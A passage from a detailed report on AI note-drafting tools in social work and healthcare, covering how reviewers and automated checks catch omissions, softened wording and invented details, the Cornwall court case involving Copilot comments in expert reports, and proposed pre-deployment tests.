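The experiment by Bedi and colleagues provides better evidence on omissions. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 38 of them without help. In those 38, they had the source in front of them and instructions to look for missing content, which are better conditions than most social workers have when they check a draft. They found 50.4% of the important omissions on average.

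The figure probably understates what the clinicians saw. A language model had already decided which omissions were important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and a clinician who disagreed about a fact's importance would count as having missed it. Two clinicians who labelled omissions separately also disagreed with each other on some, with an overlap of 0.72 for consultations and 0.85 for hospital records on a scale from 0 to 1. But disagreement of that size is unlikely to account for half of the omissions.

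A planted-error test, in which researchers put known errors into records and count how many a reviewer finds, avoids part of this problem. Biro and colleagues, who ran the audit of two scribes described earlier, published one in 2025 with physicians as reviewers. Fox and colleagues write that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, and conclude that near-blindness to omissions seems to be a weakness of language models rather than of reviewing in general.

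This is encouraging, but both rates could still be low. It also seems to conflict with *For the record*, which suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. Both may be true if doctors notice when a note lacks something every note of its kind should contain, such as a drug dose, but overlook less predictable omissions. In a family assessment, the most important facts are often unpredictable, like the boy in the wardrobe.

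Researchers have studied softened wording much less, and the worker who made the visit may find it hard to notice. When she reads "There was a physical altercation", she remembers the mother describing a hand on her throat, so the sentence seems complete to her. The manager reading it has no such memory. A colleague who was not there might therefore notice the vagueness sooner and ask what happened, although he couldn't supply the answer himself.

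Workers checking a draft from memory should catch invented events most easily, but inferences are harder to spot. A worker who believes that a father has stopped drinking may not notice that the draft states this inference as fact. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists this tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs among the reasons clinicians may accept an AI tool's errors.

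The same brief describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it is usually right. AI notes may encourage this. By one count, the 618 findings in the audit by Fox and colleagues came from about 265 separate errors, or roughly one error for every two notes. If each note contains 18 statements, as in the constructed home visit, a reviewer would read about 35 correct statements for each error.

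Complacency could also cancel much of the benefit of a better tool. As an invented example, suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 notes and workers catch 60% of them, so 40 reach the file. An improved version makes only 50 errors, but workers come to trust it and catch only 30%, so 35 reach the file. The supplier can truthfully advertise half as many errors, but the file contains only five fewer. A council that tests only the tool could not tell whether something similar was happening to it.

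A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that some doctors trust AI drafts too much. It covered 100 general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the attending physicians who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones. William Small, the lead author, warned that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The rate of editing may also be a poor measure of quality, since doctors may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or merely because it is well written.

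Other hospital evidence is more reassuring. A study of 384 discharges, published in May 2026, found that doctors used AI-generated text in 57% of the final notes. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) concludes that such drafts may ease the documentation burden when doctors review them carefully, but that missing details remain the main concern. These doctors often finished a note without any AI text, which may have helped make the tool safe. A social worker whose manager expects her to use the draft is less free to discard it.

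*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the Allegheny child welfare screening tool described at the start. A technical fault had made the tool show call screeners some wrong risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

They had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history, so a low score on an alarming referral would have seemed odd. A worker who checks a draft against a fresh memory has a similar advantage. The next reader often has only the draft, and if the later documents all come from it, nothing else in the file will contradict a softened account of a strangling. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors when they have other information, but it provides little evidence about readers who depend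 on the faulty record.

Home visits may also produce more errors for the reviewer to find. In the GP survey, 38% said that having several patients or carers in the room led to more errors, and 35% said the same of patients with complex histories. A visit to a troubled family will often involve both. 44% of the GPs found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation, and about half of the users thought the errors minor or insignificant. Respondents could report only the errors they had noticed, so the survey doesn't measure how many they missed.

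A council could measure how well its workers catch errors by planting a few in practice drafts during training. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute found current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

### The comments left in the Cornwall assessments

The experiment by Bedi and colleagues suggests that reviewers leave some known omissions uncorrected. In its second half, software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably omitted. The clinicians and the software together found 79.0% of the important omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians alone. But according to an automated check, the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by a similar amount with and without the software. This evidence is weak because no clinician scored the final summaries.

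A judgment from Truro Family Court shows a failure of review in a real case. In *Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306, heard in September, the council sought care orders for three children. The parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives abroad to care for the children. An independent social worker, acting as an expert, submitted five assessments of the parents and relatives, including updates. Courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerably more weight than those of the council's own social workers.

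Her first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, she said in reply to questions that she had made limited use of Microsoft's Copilot and had not used it for her own analysis. She also said that she had checked the reports and accepted full responsibility for their content. The later reports nevertheless contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, some of which Judge Flexman quoted. In one comment, Copilot recommended a version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". In another, it said that the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical".

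The judge saw "no significant issue" in her use of Copilot to transcribe conversations and help with grammar and spelling. He wrote that the tool was closed and secure, with no risk of publication, and that using it to improve language and presentation carried little risk. The family courts' rules require experts to account for other people's involvement in their reports, and he explained that this could also apply to AI. The High Court had already said in 2025, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, that the use of AI needs "an appropriate degree of oversight".

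The judge's point about security deals with confidentiality, but a secure tool can still record "now" as "not", so an expert who relies on it to transcribe conversations has to check the transcript. Presentation is also harder to separate from substance than it sounds. Cutting a report to half its length means choosing which facts and reasons to keep, and making it more likely to withstand cross-examination could mean removing the passages that a parent's barrister would most want to ask about. Because the drafts are not public, the comments don't prove that either happened here, but they describe much more than corrected spelling.

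The Transparency Project thought the social worker appeared not to have made the vital check before submitting the reports. She may have reviewed an earlier version and then pasted in a revision, a mistake anyone who edits with a chatbot could make. Either way, the comments were very easy to spot, because they had nothing to do with the family and a reader could see that they didn't belong without checking a recording. If a review misses errors like these, a signed statement that it took place gives little assurance that it would have caught a missing fact or a softened phrase.

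One expert's reports can't show how often this happens, but a manager had also signed off the Victorian court report that contained the passage about the doll.

### Writing as part of the judgment

Some social workers object to AI drafting even when the drafts are accurate, because they work out what they think by writing. They worry that the tools remove their professional judgment, according to *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published by the British Association of Social Workers.

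A worker writing her own case record might note that a mother has ended her relationship and, two lines later, that the boy hides when the man comes round. Writing both sentences gives the worker a chance to notice that they don't fit together. If an AI tool drafts the record and puts them under separate headings, "Relationships" and "Child's behaviour", she can confirm that each is accurate without comparing them or assessing what they mean together for the family.

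Other workers, by contrast, said that the tools recorded information "they might otherwise forget" and left them freer to pay attention to the person in front of them. A worker who is not looking down at a notebook is more likely to see a child glance at the door. She may also ask a better next question and learn something that careful writing afterwards could not supply.

Both accounts are plausible, and a council doesn't have to choose between them because they concern different parts of the job. The tool can draft the record of what people said, while the worker writes what she saw and what she thinks it means. If she writes down the few facts that worry her before she opens the draft, she can check whether each one is there. This takes a few minutes while the visit is still fresh in her mind, and it is much easier than reading a fluent page and trying to sense what is missing. It won't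 help with facts whose importance she didn't recognise, such as the grandmother's passing remark about tablets. For those, she would still need the recording or transcript.

### Who answers for an error

The worker who signs the record also takes the blame for its errors. Social Work England's professional standards require social workers to keep accurate records and document how they reach their decisions, and a BASW headline warns that they risk legal action over AI inaccuracies. This gives workers a strong reason to check the text, but it also lets suppliers and employers deflect blame by saying that the worker approved it.

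The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. A social worker fits this description fairly well. Her council decides which tool and template she uses, when recordings are deleted and how many cases she handles. She can refuse to sign an inaccurate note, but she can't give herself more time to check notes for errors.

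The worker who checks a record need not be the only one responsible for its errors. After the Victorian court report, the privacy regulator found that the department had breached its duties and issued its orders to the department. British data protection law likewise makes the organisation that controls personal data, in most of these cases the council, responsible for its accuracy. To share the responsibility fairly, a council would record how long its workers spend on checks and what they find, so that an unmanageable workload became the council's problem as well as theirs.

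Courts can also trust the evidence less. In *Godwin v Godwin*, a civil case, Judge Klein could not be sure how witnesses had used ChatGPT or whether their statements were in their own words, as the rules required. He therefore treated their evidence with caution, according to the law firm CMS. This is fair to the other side in a dispute between adults. In a care case, caution about a social worker's evidence could lead the court to give too little weight to a true account of abuse, and the child would suffer for the council's poor checking.

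A lecture on family justice published in April by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) said that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools. In October the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). A similar rule in family courts would help only a little if it required no more than a declaration, because the expert in Cornwall had declared her use of Copilot before the comments appeared. A judge would learn more from knowing when the worker checked the note, whether she checked it against the recording or her memory, and whether the recording still exists.

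## What automated checks find and miss

Software can compare every draft with its source before a worker reads it, and it applies the same check to the fiftieth note of the day as to the first. A simple check by a language model costs about half a US cent per note. But most checks start from the sentences in the draft and look for support in the source, so they find additions far more often than omissions.

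In the constructed home visit, for example, the first draft includes a made-up parenting course and plays down a grab to the throat as "an argument". It also leaves out the former partner's overnight stays, the boy's hiding in a wardrobe, and the mother's failure to answer her domestic abuse worker's calls.

### How the common checks work

The oldest checks count the words a draft shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE is the best-known family of these scores. Suppose the reference says "Former partner grabbed mother by the throat during an argument." The draft's sentence, "Mother reported an argument with her former partner", contains five of those ten words, so its recall is 50%. "Her ex seized her throat while they were fighting" conveys the danger much better but scores only 10%, because "throat" is the only match. A whole note's score will drop slightly if the reference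 mentions the wardrobe and the draft doesn't. But harmless rewording also lowers the score, and the score doesn't show which fact is missing.

The clinician's note used as the reference may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' notes against transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per British note and 7.1 per American note. In one case, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. These averages may be too high, because a language model counted the discrepancies by a strict standard and the British notes were brief by design. Even so, a check against such notes could lower a tool's score for recording a fact the clinician had left out.

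An entailment check needs no reference. A model trained on pairs of sentences estimates whether the source implies each sentence of the draft. It flags the parenting course but accepts "an argument", for the reason given earlier, and it misses the wardrobe because the draft has no sentence about it. People who grade summaries may also accept "an argument". The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details or uses broader terms, so an automatic check that accepted the phrase would agree with annotators who followed those rules.

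Some sentences are half true, such as "The baby's vaccinations are up to date and Mother has agreed to attend a parenting course." Tools such as FActScore therefore have a language model split the draft into single claims and check each one separately, which isolates the invented half. The share of claims that the source supports is the precision measure described earlier. Splitting the sentence about the argument yields only smaller true claims (there was an argument, and it was with her former partner), so the check still misses the softening.

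A grounding check compares the draft with the passages returned by a search, as in the barring service's tool. For a single visit, it would give much the same results as an entailment check. But it can fail months later, when a tool summarises the whole file, including the first draft. A search for "parenting course" then returns that draft, which supports the invented detail.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives both the source and the draft, with instructions to report errors or give a score. Only this check could in principle report and explain all five errors, but much depends on the instructions. Fox and colleagues published the prompt for a judge they use in their own commercial evaluations, which includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors."

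| Check | Invented parenting course | "An argument" for a grab to the throat | Three missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference | Slightly lower score | Slightly lower score | Slightly lower score, if the reference has them |
| Entailment | Reported | Accepted | Not tested |
| Single claims | Reported | Accepted | Not tested |
| Grounding | Reported, unless the file contains an earlier draft | Accepted | Not tested |
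| LLM judge | Usually reported | Depends on the instructions | Often missed |

### Five hundred pairs of notes

Fox and colleagues needed notes with known gaps to measure how often judges miss omissions. They had a model list the facts of each consultation from the transcript alone, and other models audited the list. They then repaired the clinician's note until it matched the list, and made a copy with exactly one error. This produced 500 pairs, and the main results use 495 of them. Of those, 293 had a flawed note that lacked a fact, and 202 had one with something added or altered. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

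They tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices: whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it ran once or eight times. A judge earned a point for each pair in which it scored the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5. The judges averaged 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the best judge gave the complete and incomplete notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs and scored the incomplete note higher in about 16%.

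In ordinary use, a judge has only one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, the judge that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Rewording the instructions mostly changed how readily the judges flagged notes and did little to help them distinguish good notes from bad. Deleting the line about omissions from the commercial judge's prompt lowered its detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. No other rewording helped without adding false alarms, and even with this one the judge scored only 0.56 on the paired test. Fox and colleagues also used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its most promising gain, on 20 consultations,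 disappeared on 47 others.

This is likely because, when something is omitted, there is no statement for the judge to look up, so it has to work out everything the note should contain before it can detect a gap.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found the same weakness in a much simpler task. They gave 14 language models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines. The models had to list the missing lines. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that penalises both failing to list missing lines and listing lines that were not missing. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tested found nearly all the added lines.

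Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to relate. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. Markers would not help with case records, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher. But checking a case note is harder than spotting a missing line of verse, because a note rewords almost everything and should leave out most of the transcript.

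Two independent studies from 2026 found similar problems in other material. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete. The models scored 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Giving the models worked examples made them flag more answers but made them no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

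When model judges and clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning against lifting weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia. There was no transcript to check these answers against, so the study tests a model's judgment of what is important more than its ability to compare two documents.

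In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. This suggests that models' difficulty in spotting omissions is not limited to medicine.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the one open question with many closed ones. For the home visit, a model would first list the facts in the recording without seeing the draft note. It would then answer a question about each fact, such as whether the note records that the boy hides in a wardrobe when the man comes round. Because the model has a specific fact to look for, it can find that the note omits it.

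The researchers built two versions. One is a pipeline of separate steps that lists about 38 facts per consultation, grades their importance, checks each against the note, and raises a flag if a critical one is missing. The other is a single prompt, written by the optimiser, that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. This prompt worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length before answering.

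| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the worker receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Giving the judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. With the list in its prompt, it reached 0.63 when it still gave one overall score and 0.79 when it gave a separate verdict on each fact. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an overall score, whereas a separate verdict records the omission directly. Longer reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, but only raised its result to 0.67.

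Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes omit something important, close to the share in the audit of medical scribes. At these rates, the pipeline would flag about 37 of them, miss 113 and wrongly flag 23 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 55, miss 95 and wrongly flag 53. Either could help a worker find some errors she would have overlooked, but a note that passes could easily still have a gap. If workers skipped their own check when a note passed, more errors could stay in the file than if they had no software.

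These rates come from notes with one planted error, and they changed a great deal when Fox and colleagues ran the same checks on 261 notes by commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Real notes leave out more facts, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. A council would therefore have to set the cut-off using its own notes.

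Both methods nearly always fail when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note, usually under a heading the next reader may not check. The software finds the fact and passes the note. Fox and colleagues had 57 such pairs, in which the pipeline flagged none of the flawed notes and the single prompt flagged four. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

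The pipeline is also poor at finding invented statements, because adding a sentence doesn't remove any fact on the list. A council that used it would need a faithfulness check as well.

A more basic worry is that a language model writes the list. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set, and that they mostly err by leaving members out. If the model overlooks the grandmother's remark that her son "is back on the tablets", no later step will check for it. More encouragingly, Fox and colleagues' model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for scripted consultations. But these were short medical conversations, and a family visit may contain more remarks whose importance depends on what happened years ago.

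Composo, the evaluation company behind the study, has a larger stake in this result than in the audit of scribes, because it designed the pipeline. The pipeline may also have had an advantage because it starts by listing the transcript's facts, as Fox and colleagues did when they built the test. They point out that a simple fact-checking recipe with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which was which. No outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are failures of documentation. The finding that judges miss omissions is better supported than the size of the improvement, because independent researchers have found the same weakness and the company's own judge was among those that did badly. The choice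 of model also matters. An ordinary judge built on a Google model caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, with only 2% false alarms, although it was still far better at finding additions.

### Deciding which facts matter

A check that reported every missing fact would be useless, because a good note leaves out many true facts. The simple recipe looked for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. The pipeline avoids this by flagging a note only when a critical fact is missing. When Fox and colleagues had it also flag missing facts of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

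Under the written rubric, an error is critical if it would plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different, or if it removes a safety net. That is close to the definition of a consequential error, and a council could adapt it by changing "clinician" to "screening worker" or "judge". Applying it consistently is harder. Two models using the rubric disagreed on 93 of 613 facts. When the physician graded ten facts the pipeline had flagged, all ten seemed clinically material, but only one seemed critical at first and six did after a second look with more context.

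Scores also have to reflect these grades. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that completeness can't be measured as the share of items covered, because a model can do well on low-stakes items while omitting urgent ones. It proposes that a safety-critical omission should cap the whole score. Under this rule, the home visit draft that kept 85% of the facts would fail for leaving out the wardrobe, however much it recorded about the fridge and the boiler.

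The software that Bedi and colleagues gave to their clinicians instead uses a model to score every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The researchers set the thresholds to miss, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions. The software found about nine in ten of the omissions labelled by a stronger model, but it marked 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts and 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents. Even at 29%, a worker would have about 175 sentences to read for a home visit of 600 sentences.

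In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn what matters from clinicians' past behaviour. They took 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. A model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the underlying notes by whether the doctor's summary reflected it, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to use. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers them, and the system shows the clinician any that are missing.

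Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of 250 from a system in which a language model judged importance. Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Both clinicians confirmed only 71 of the 141, and they saw no decoy suggestions to test how readily they said yes. Nobody measured how many omissions the system missed. The 100 sentences it selected included only about half of the sentences that the labels linked to doctors' summaries.

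A council with thousands of old assessments could build a similar model, but it would miss some of what social workers habitually leave out. The model estimates what a professional would include, which is not always what the next reader needs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries "may not capture all clinically important information". Occasional omissions should do little harm, because if one worker in five forgets to mention a child's hiding place, the model still learns from the other four to include it.

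A model trained on past assessments would reproduce the habits that assessors share. If those assessments dismissed grandparents' reports, as happened in the Star Hobson case, the model would rank such reports low and would not flag an AI draft that left one out. It would also have difficulty detecting the pattern in the seven missed appointments described earlier, because it scores each sentence separately and no single entry looks important. Training it on assessments that experienced reviewers had corrected might help, but only with habits that the reviewers did not share.

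Such a council would also need enough records from before it adopted AI drafting. If it trained the model on newer records, the model would learn to treat whatever the drafting tool tends to omit as unimportant.

### A check for softened wording

In one respect, softened wording should be easier to check for than an omission, because the source and the draft both contain a passage about the event. A check would have to compare the two passages separately on severity, certainty and agency. It would also need a rule for when a difference matters, because almost every summary is less specific than its source.

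The methods that list facts first don't fully meet these needs. The pipeline can mark a fact as partly recorded, which seems to fit a grab to the throat written up as "an argument", but Fox and colleagues found that a diagnostic based on this verdict did not hold up on new notes. Their rubric also treats hardening as more serious than softening. It lists a tentative impression turned into a certainty as critical, but "compressed phrasing that loses nuance without inverting meaning" as only supporting. A grader who followed the second example could rate the omission of the grab too low to trigger a flag, although the rubric's question about what the next reader would do supports a higher rating.

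Belem and colleagues validated a check for changes in certainty, using a model to compare an original sentence with its rewrite. Its results matched human ratings well, but they tested it on scientific papers and X-ray reports, not case records. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a similar check on summaries and has a separate label for claims that are present but weaker than in the source. On agency, *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* asks whether news summarisers reproduce wording that obscures police responsibility, but it doesn't supply a test.

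There seems to be no validated check for severity or agency in case records. A check for certainty can't replace one, because a draft can lose both while staying just as certain. This happens if a mother says firmly that he grabbed her by the throat and the draft says just as firmly that they had an argument.

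## Tests before deployment that would find consequential errors

To learn how often consequential errors get past its drafting tool, automated check and review policy, a council has to test all three together on cases where the facts are already known, but agencies have mostly measured other things.

### What agencies have measured

Most councils judge their transcription tools by productivity, such as time saved on paperwork or the number of cases staff get through, according to Ada Lovelace Institute findings reported in Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. The Local Government Association describes a pilot in Kingston that began with three social workers and grew to more than ten. Staff reported how much time they saved and what they did with it. The time needed to write up a supervision fell from 40 minutes to under ten,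 and the council calculated the net financial benefit of each write-up.

Kingston learned about some errors through user feedback, and Beam reduced the effect of background noise as a result. But if a draft omits the boy in the wardrobe and the worker has forgotten him too, the worker will be satisfied with the draft and won't report the omission.

National evidence has the same gap. When the government launched its social care guidance in November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care cited Swindon's time savings and a Peterborough assistant called Hey Geraldine, which had answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes on each. The department gave no error rate for either. In March 2026, the Department for Education launched a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, because it had "limited information" on how councils were using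 the technology. Ofsted, which inspects children's services, says it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI for inspection.

### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office has gone further than most councils. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Much as in child protection, a fact missing from a summary matters because the reader is judging whether someone will come to harm.

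The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used AI summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without them in each phase. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, or 32% faster, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without them.

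Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This gave the Home Office an error rate, but all the later results concern summaries that specialists had already passed, so nobody found out whether decision-makers would have spotted the faulty ones.

The Home Office then had assessors review a sample of decisions. The assessors upheld similar proportions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse. It did not publish the sample size. Participants logged 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the other. Even if assessors had reviewed all of them and upheld 90% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points either way, so the review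 could have missed a modest decline in quality.

None of the decision-makers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them, as the experiment with the stigmatising hospital note suggested. Of the 26 users who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% found that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The designers had left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple.

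*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objects that nobody outside the Home Office can tell what "inaccurate" meant. The 9% could be invented persecution, missing torture or wrong dates. The opinion adds that the Home Office has published no benchmark for an acceptable rate, and that applicants never see the summary and so can't correct it. It says a quality test should measure whether the summaries identified the facts that matter to the claim. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions made with the tools.

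The opinion argues for a client's position from public documents, and one of its criticisms seems to go too far. It treats the quality check as a comparison of how many decisions reached the same outcome, but the evaluation's wording suggests that assessors judged whether each decision was sound. The opinion's point about facts still holds, because a decision can look sound to an assessor who doesn't notice what the summary left out.

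The lawyers also suspect that decision-makers rely on the summaries instead of reading the transcripts, because otherwise the summaries would save little time. The time saved doesn't prove this, since people can read 50 pages faster once they know the outline. A log of which pages decision-makers opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

When asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister responsible repeated the figures from the 2024 pilot in a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The tool went into operation a week later, on 27 April. The next day, the minister wrote in another answer that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that the approach to ongoing evaluation of the tool "is being set out". The Home Office's own evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring from the early stages of any rollout.

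### What official guidance asks for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks health and care organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log of the ways a product could cause harm. They must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that they have controlled those risks. The hazards it describes include notes that omit critical information or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Organisations should ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, audit notes after launch, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months, and suppliers must still follow the rules during it.

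This is a sensible list, but it leaves each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy. Suppliers self-certify for NHS England's national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that each submission is complete.

In July 2026 the medicines regulator decided that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. In earlier guidance, NHS England had expected products that summarise to count as medical devices. Its letter announcing the change, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), stresses that NHS organisations remain responsible for safe use. It asks boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including "at AI model update milestones".

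The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care describe their November 2026 social care guidance as a foundation, with further resources to follow. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires care providers to have a member of staff check AI-written care plans for accuracy, and acknowledges that there is little evidence that AI can write truly personalised ones.

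The government's general *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* covers a tool's effects on public services and leaves technical testing to other guidance, though it calls such testing crucial. Consequential errors involve both technical faults and effects on services. A technical test can show that a draft left out the wardrobe, and an impact evaluation can show that a team made fewer visits, but neither alone can show that the omission led to fewer visits. Five proposed tests, mostly adapted from medical research, could together show this. No council seems to have published results from the full set.

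### Scripted visits with planted risk facts

A council could test the tool by having a social worker use it on a visit to a family played by actors. The scriptwriters decide beforehand which facts bear on risk and how each will come up. The mother might describe one plainly, mention another while looking for a school shoe, and deny a third. A fourth might be clear only from two remarks made half an hour apart. Kingston had staff role-play visits when training them to use Magic Notes, so a council could extend an exercise its staff already know.

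Two markers, who don't know which product wrote the draft, look for each planted fact and record whether the draft keeps it, softens it, hardens it or leaves it out. As under the strict check described earlier, a draft that describes a grab to the throat as "an argument" would not count as keeping the fact. The markers then check every statement in the draft against the recording to find anything the product invented.

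The script should also include situations in which the AI might add false details. The template can have a heading for something nobody discusses, and the family can sit in silence for a minute with the television on. In another case, the father can describe the sleeping baby by telephone, to test whether the draft records his account as something the worker saw.

The main measure is the share of notes with at least one serious error, because an average can hide the worst notes. If ten visits each contain four risk facts and the drafts keep 36 of the 40, recall is 90% whether the missing four come from four different notes or from a single note that describes a dangerous home as safe. The council should also count fabricated details per note and run each recording through the tool several times, because drafts vary between runs.

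### Pairs that differ in one respect

Testers can adapt Rickman's experiment with women's and men's care records to speech. Two actors with different accents perform the same script, or only one of two families speaks through an interpreter. Markers who can't tell which version each draft came from then compare what the drafts kept.

Suppose a council tests 100 pairs of recordings, one in each accent, with one serious risk fact in each pair. Both drafts keep the fact in 80 pairs and lose it in five. Only the draft for the first accent loses it in three pairs, and only the draft for the second loses it in 12. The comparison between accents depends on these last 15 pairs, because the results match in the other 85. If accent made no difference, the 15 should divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The council would have reason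 to investigate, but it should first run identical recordings twice to see how much drafts vary even when the accent is the same.

The pair can also differ in the risk fact itself. In one version the mother reports that her former partner shouted at her, and in the other that he grabbed her by the throat. If both drafts read "Mother reported an argument", the tool has omitted the difference the next reader needs. This tests directly for softened wording, and it can cover domestic violence, which Rickman had to exclude.

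Pairs reveal only differences. A tool that loses the wardrobe from every draft, whatever the family's accent, will pass.

### Planted errors on an ordinary working day

The next test measures whether reviewers catch errors in the drafts. A social worker makes a scripted visit, and the evaluators alter the draft before it arrives in her usual queue, among her real cases. They might remove the mother's unanswered calls to her domestic abuse worker, understate the assault, or add an agreement to attend a parenting course. Staff agree beforehand to take part at some point over the next few months, but don't know which drafts contain errors. The altered drafts concern invented families and stay out of the live case system.

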